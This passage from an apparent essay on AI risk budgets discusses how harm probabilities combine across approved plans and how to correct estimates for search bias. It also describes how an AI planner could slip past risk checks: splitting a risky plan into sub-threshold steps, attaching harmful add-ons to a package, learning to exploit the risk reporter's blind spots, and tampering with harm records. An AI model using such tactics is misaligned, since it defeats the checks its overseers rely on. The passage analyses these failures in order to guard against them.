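The running account adds up the plans' probabilities of harm. This sum is never lower than the chance of at least one harm, whether or not the plans are independent, as long as each probability takes the other plans into account.

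Shared causes can make the chance of at least one harm much lower than the sum of the individual chances. If 10,000 weather programmes would all fail in the same rare volcanic winter and otherwise all succeed, the chance of at least one famine is 1 in 10,000, compared with 63% if they failed independently. The average is still one famine, but there would be either none or 10,000, which would kill a billion people. A budget that limits only the chance of at least one famine would make the programmes with a shared cause look about 6,000 times safer, so it should also limit the chance of many famines at once.

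A calculation in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* shows how much it can matter whether mistakes are independent. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users only if its guardrail misjudges 100 critical replies to each of them. If 1% of possible predictors would misjudge any given reply, and the mistakes are independent, the share that would misjudge all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. If a single misunderstanding caused all the mistakes, the share would be 1%.

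Plans can also change each other's risks. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, describes a bomb that a technician can defuse by cutting either of two wires, but that explodes if she cuts both. Two weather programmes might each be safe alone but dangerous together if they draw rain from the same monsoon. Adding up separate reports would leave out this interaction, so the reporter has to estimate each new plan's risk given the plans already approved.

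### Limits for one output and for a whole run

Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail with a threshold for each output and a limit for the whole run, both measured in added log-odds of harm. A run can exceed its limit even if every output stays under its threshold. For example, ten outputs in a row that each nearly double the odds could together raise a 1 in a million chance of harm to about 1 in 1,000.

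Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They write that even with a perfectly honest predictor, designers have to check or assume that the whole run stays within its limit. Designers must also establish how the changes from single outputs combine. For a run of limited length, they could then divide the total into fixed thresholds or keep a running budget. The paper leaves to future work whether to reset the account or let it accumulate.

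The guardrail measures the risk each output adds with all the others held fixed, so adding up its measurements can understate the total risk. Suppose either of two answers would give a poisoner the one step they lack. If one answer is going out anyway, withholding the other changes nothing, so each can seem to add no risk, and a running account would record zero for both. One solution is to measure the outputs in order, each with the earlier ones released and all later ones withheld. The measured changes would then add up to the change over the whole run, and the risk from the two answers would be counted under the first.

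### Two acts under the threshold

Moral philosophers have argued about the same gap. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) describes a case in which two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop them only by shooting them. You believe that you should kill a deliberate attacker to save others but must never kill an innocent person, and you don't know whether the skiers realise what they are doing.

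Suppose you may shoot a skier when the chance that he is innocent is below 5%. Each of two skiers has a 4% chance of being innocent, independently of the other, so you may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%, so it seems you may not shoot both. Huemer points out that this violates the plausible principle that if doing A is right whether or not you do B, and doing B is right whether or not you do A, then doing both is right.

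One response is to apply the threshold to the whole sequence of acts. Huemer objects that this would forbid almost any system of criminal justice. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the threshold, the chance of convicting at least one innocent person over millions of trials would almost certainly exceed it. If each jury counted only its own past verdicts, a defendant's fate could depend on whether the jurors had served before.

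Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, instead judges each choice separately. On this view you may shoot both skiers, even with a single bullet, as long as you could also have shot either one alone. If the only possible shot would kill both, you may not take it. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive, but finds it less implausible than the alternatives. One alternative implies that two people may face the same risk and only one be allowed to take it, because the other has used up more of their lifetime "moral risk budget".

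These are good objections to budgets for absolute moral prohibitions, but they are weaker against a budget for AI plans. Unlike a defendant, a plan has no claim to be judged on the evidence in its own case. The same officials are also responsible for the whole series of plans, and they can make the budget larger when the series would do more good. Some unfairness remains, since people in a river basin could lose a good programme because other basins applied first.

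Limiting the risk to each person instead of the risk from each plan has a worse result. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a war either by shooting a man with a 10.1% chance of being innocent or by having a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. A limit of 10% per person rules out the shooting but allows destroying the city, because each resident of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk. Huemer proposes giving up absolute limits and weighting each reason by its probability, which is close to the expected-value rule.

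### Splitting one plan into steps

If officials limit the risk of each plan but not the combined risk, an AI can get a dangerous plan approved by splitting it into smaller ones. Suppose officials reject any plan with more than a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing famine. They would reject the weather programme, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance. If the AI submitted it as ten one-year plans, each would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance and would be approved. The AI could do this while reporting every probability truthfully and without intending to deceive anyone, because training that rewards approval would teach it that small requests succeed.

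Splitting can also change the refusal baseline. Suppose that after five years farmers have switched to crops that need the extra rain, so stopping now carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of famine. If continuing carries a 1 in 2,000 chance, a guardrail that measures added risk would allow it because it is safer than stopping. But officials would have refused the whole programme at the start for a fifth of that risk.

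People should judge a series of steps as a whole. When the AI proposes the first step, they can ask the reporter how likely the harm is if they approve that step and then keep applying the same approval rule to whatever the AI proposes next. They should also add the risk from every step to a single running total for each harm event, whichever AI submits the step. They can still approve a plan in stages, which is often wise because it lets them stop partway.

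Approvers still have to judge each part of a package as well as the whole. On the reported figures, the weather programme saves 182 lives on average. If the AI attached a useless experiment that would kill 100 people on average, the package would still pass the expected-value rule, with an expected gain of 82 lives.

### Why the lowest report is too low

A risk budget depends on accurate reports, and choosing the safest-looking of many plans makes even honest reports misleading. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is right on average. This is because an option often looks best partly because its estimate is too high.

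The same bias appears when people choose the plan with the lowest estimated risk. The lowest report can't be higher than the report on the safest plan, so if reports are right on average, the lowest one averages no more than the safest plan's true risk. The chosen plan is at least as risky as the safest one, so its report tends to understate its risk. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives this bias for decisions that minimize an estimated quantity, and relates it to overfitting, in which a machine-learning model fits the noise in its data.

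Suppose an AI considers 100 plans that each have a true risk of 1 in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴, and that reports are typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. In powers of ten, each report's exponent is −4 plus an error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for how far the most extreme of n such errors lies from the middle, on average:

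(0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ standard deviations

For 100 plans, this is 2.5, so the lowest report has an exponent of about −6.5, or a probability of 3 in 10 million.

| Plans considered | Lowest report, typically | Too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 in a million | 35 |
| 100 | 3 in 10 million | 300 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 in 100 million | 7,000 |
| 1 million | 1.4 in a billion | 70,000 |

If the harm were a global collapse, the risk of the plan chosen from 10,000 would seem to be below the break-even probability of 1 in 40 million, but its true risk would be 4,000 times that probability.

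The bias shrinks when the plans differ in true value. In Smith and Winkler's example with three equally good options, the one with the best estimate turns out worse than estimated by 0.85 standard deviations on average. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, this shortfall drops to 0.54 (the original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, corrected in 2007). People would then pick the best option 73% of the time, so searching is worthwhile even though the winning estimate is too favourable.

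The curse can also change which plan is chosen. A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, an online explainer, imagines ten boxes of gold coins. One is reliably labeled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels are unreliable and range from 36 to 60. Anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of about 50. Similarly, if reports on novel plans are less accurate than reports on familiar ones, the plan with the lowest reported probability of harm will tend to be a novel one, even if a familiar one is safer.

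### When the planner learns the reporter's mistakes

In the cases so far, the errors have been random and the planner has only picked from a list. Training a planner against the reporter is more dangerous. If the planner is rewarded whenever the reporter gives a low probability of harm, it will learn to produce the kinds of plan whose risk the reporter underestimates.

Suppose the reporter is accurate on 999 out of every 1,000 plans, but for the remaining one it reports a risk of 1 in a billion when the true risk is 1 in 100. A planner that drew 100 plans at random would have about a 10% chance of including one of these misjudged plans, and would then probably select it. A planner trained on a million plans would have encountered about 1,000 misjudged ones, and could learn to propose only plans of that kind. The reporter would still look accurate on a random sample of plans.

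In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that the agent proposing actions has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. Their later safety argument doesn't solve this problem. It relies on the claim that a predictor causes disaster only if many of its errors are coordinated, which is unlikely when nothing in its training rewards such a pattern. The argument doesn't cover harm from ordinary, uncoordinated errors, and a planner that searches for these errors can coordinate them itself by choosing plans that depend on them.

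### Remedies and their costs

When errors in the reports are random, Smith and Winkler recommend correcting for the search across plans by combining each report with what people already know about such plans. Suppose the plans' true risks typically vary tenfold in either direction around 1 in 10,000, and reports err by the same factor. The report and the prior knowledge then get equal weight. The lowest of 100 reports would be about 3 in 100 million, and the corrected estimate would be about 2 in a million, which is halfway back to 1 in 10,000 in powers of ten. The expected-value rule needs the average probability, which is about 6 in a million. It is higher because a true risk ten times above the estimate raises the average more than one ten times below lowers it.

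This requires knowing how much plans differ and how reliable the reports are. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who published a similar paper in 2007, notes that both papers use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate such differences from the whole set of reports. If people can't do that, they can multiply the lowest report by the factor in the table above, but this will overstate the risk of a plan that really is safer. They also need to know how many plans the AI considered, including those it discarded without showing anyone. If the AI searched a million plans and people assume it searched 100, the corrected figure will be about 230 times too low.

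Officials can avoid bias from the search by getting a fresh report on the chosen plan, provided its errors are independent of the original's. Only that plan needs a second analysis. The benefit disappears if officials keep trying plans until one passes. Suppose the limit is 1 in 100,000, the true risks are all 1 in 10,000, and a fresh report is again typically wrong by a factor of ten. Each plan then has about a 16% chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one of the first ten passes is about 82%. Officials should limit the number of attempts in advance, or count the attempts as part of the search.

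**Keeping the reporter's scores out of the planner's training** removes the reward for finding blind spots, but it also removes what may be the best available guide to safe plans, so officials will have to refuse more proposals. A developer who trains the planner on which plans people approved is still training it indirectly on the reporter's judgments. And a planner that can question the reporter freely while it works can look for blind spots without any training. Developers could let the planner learn from one reporter and have a different one judge its final plans, but this helps only if the two have different blind spots.

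People can check whether the reporter is calibrated on the plans they approve, where its errors do harm, by keeping records of what happens after approval. Near misses are much more informative than disasters, which are rare. Suppose the reporter gives each of 100 independent weather programmes a 5% chance of running grain stocks dangerously low, and says that 1 in 500 of those shortages leads to famine. Each programme then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a famine, so all 100 have only about a 1% chance of causing even one, and counting famines would reveal very little. But people should see about five shortages. If they see 15, which would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 times, the reporter has probably underestimated the risk of famine as well as shortage. Fifteen shortages from a single drought would be much weaker evidence, because they wouldn't be independent.

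Good records take years and money to compile, and developers may have replaced the AI that reported the probabilities before the records are complete. The records also don't show what refused plans would have done, so people rarely find out that they were too cautious.

The records can be wrong. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm happens with one that predicts when somebody records it. As long as the recording works, both make the same predictions, so data can't distinguish them. If the recording fails, the data will favour the second, which is wrong. They propose keeping both theories under consideration and counting tampering with the records as a harm, so that the system can avoid even the first instance of it. For the weather programme, that means including a falsified death count in the harm event, and having deaths counted by people who answer to neither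 the AI nor the officials who approved its plan.
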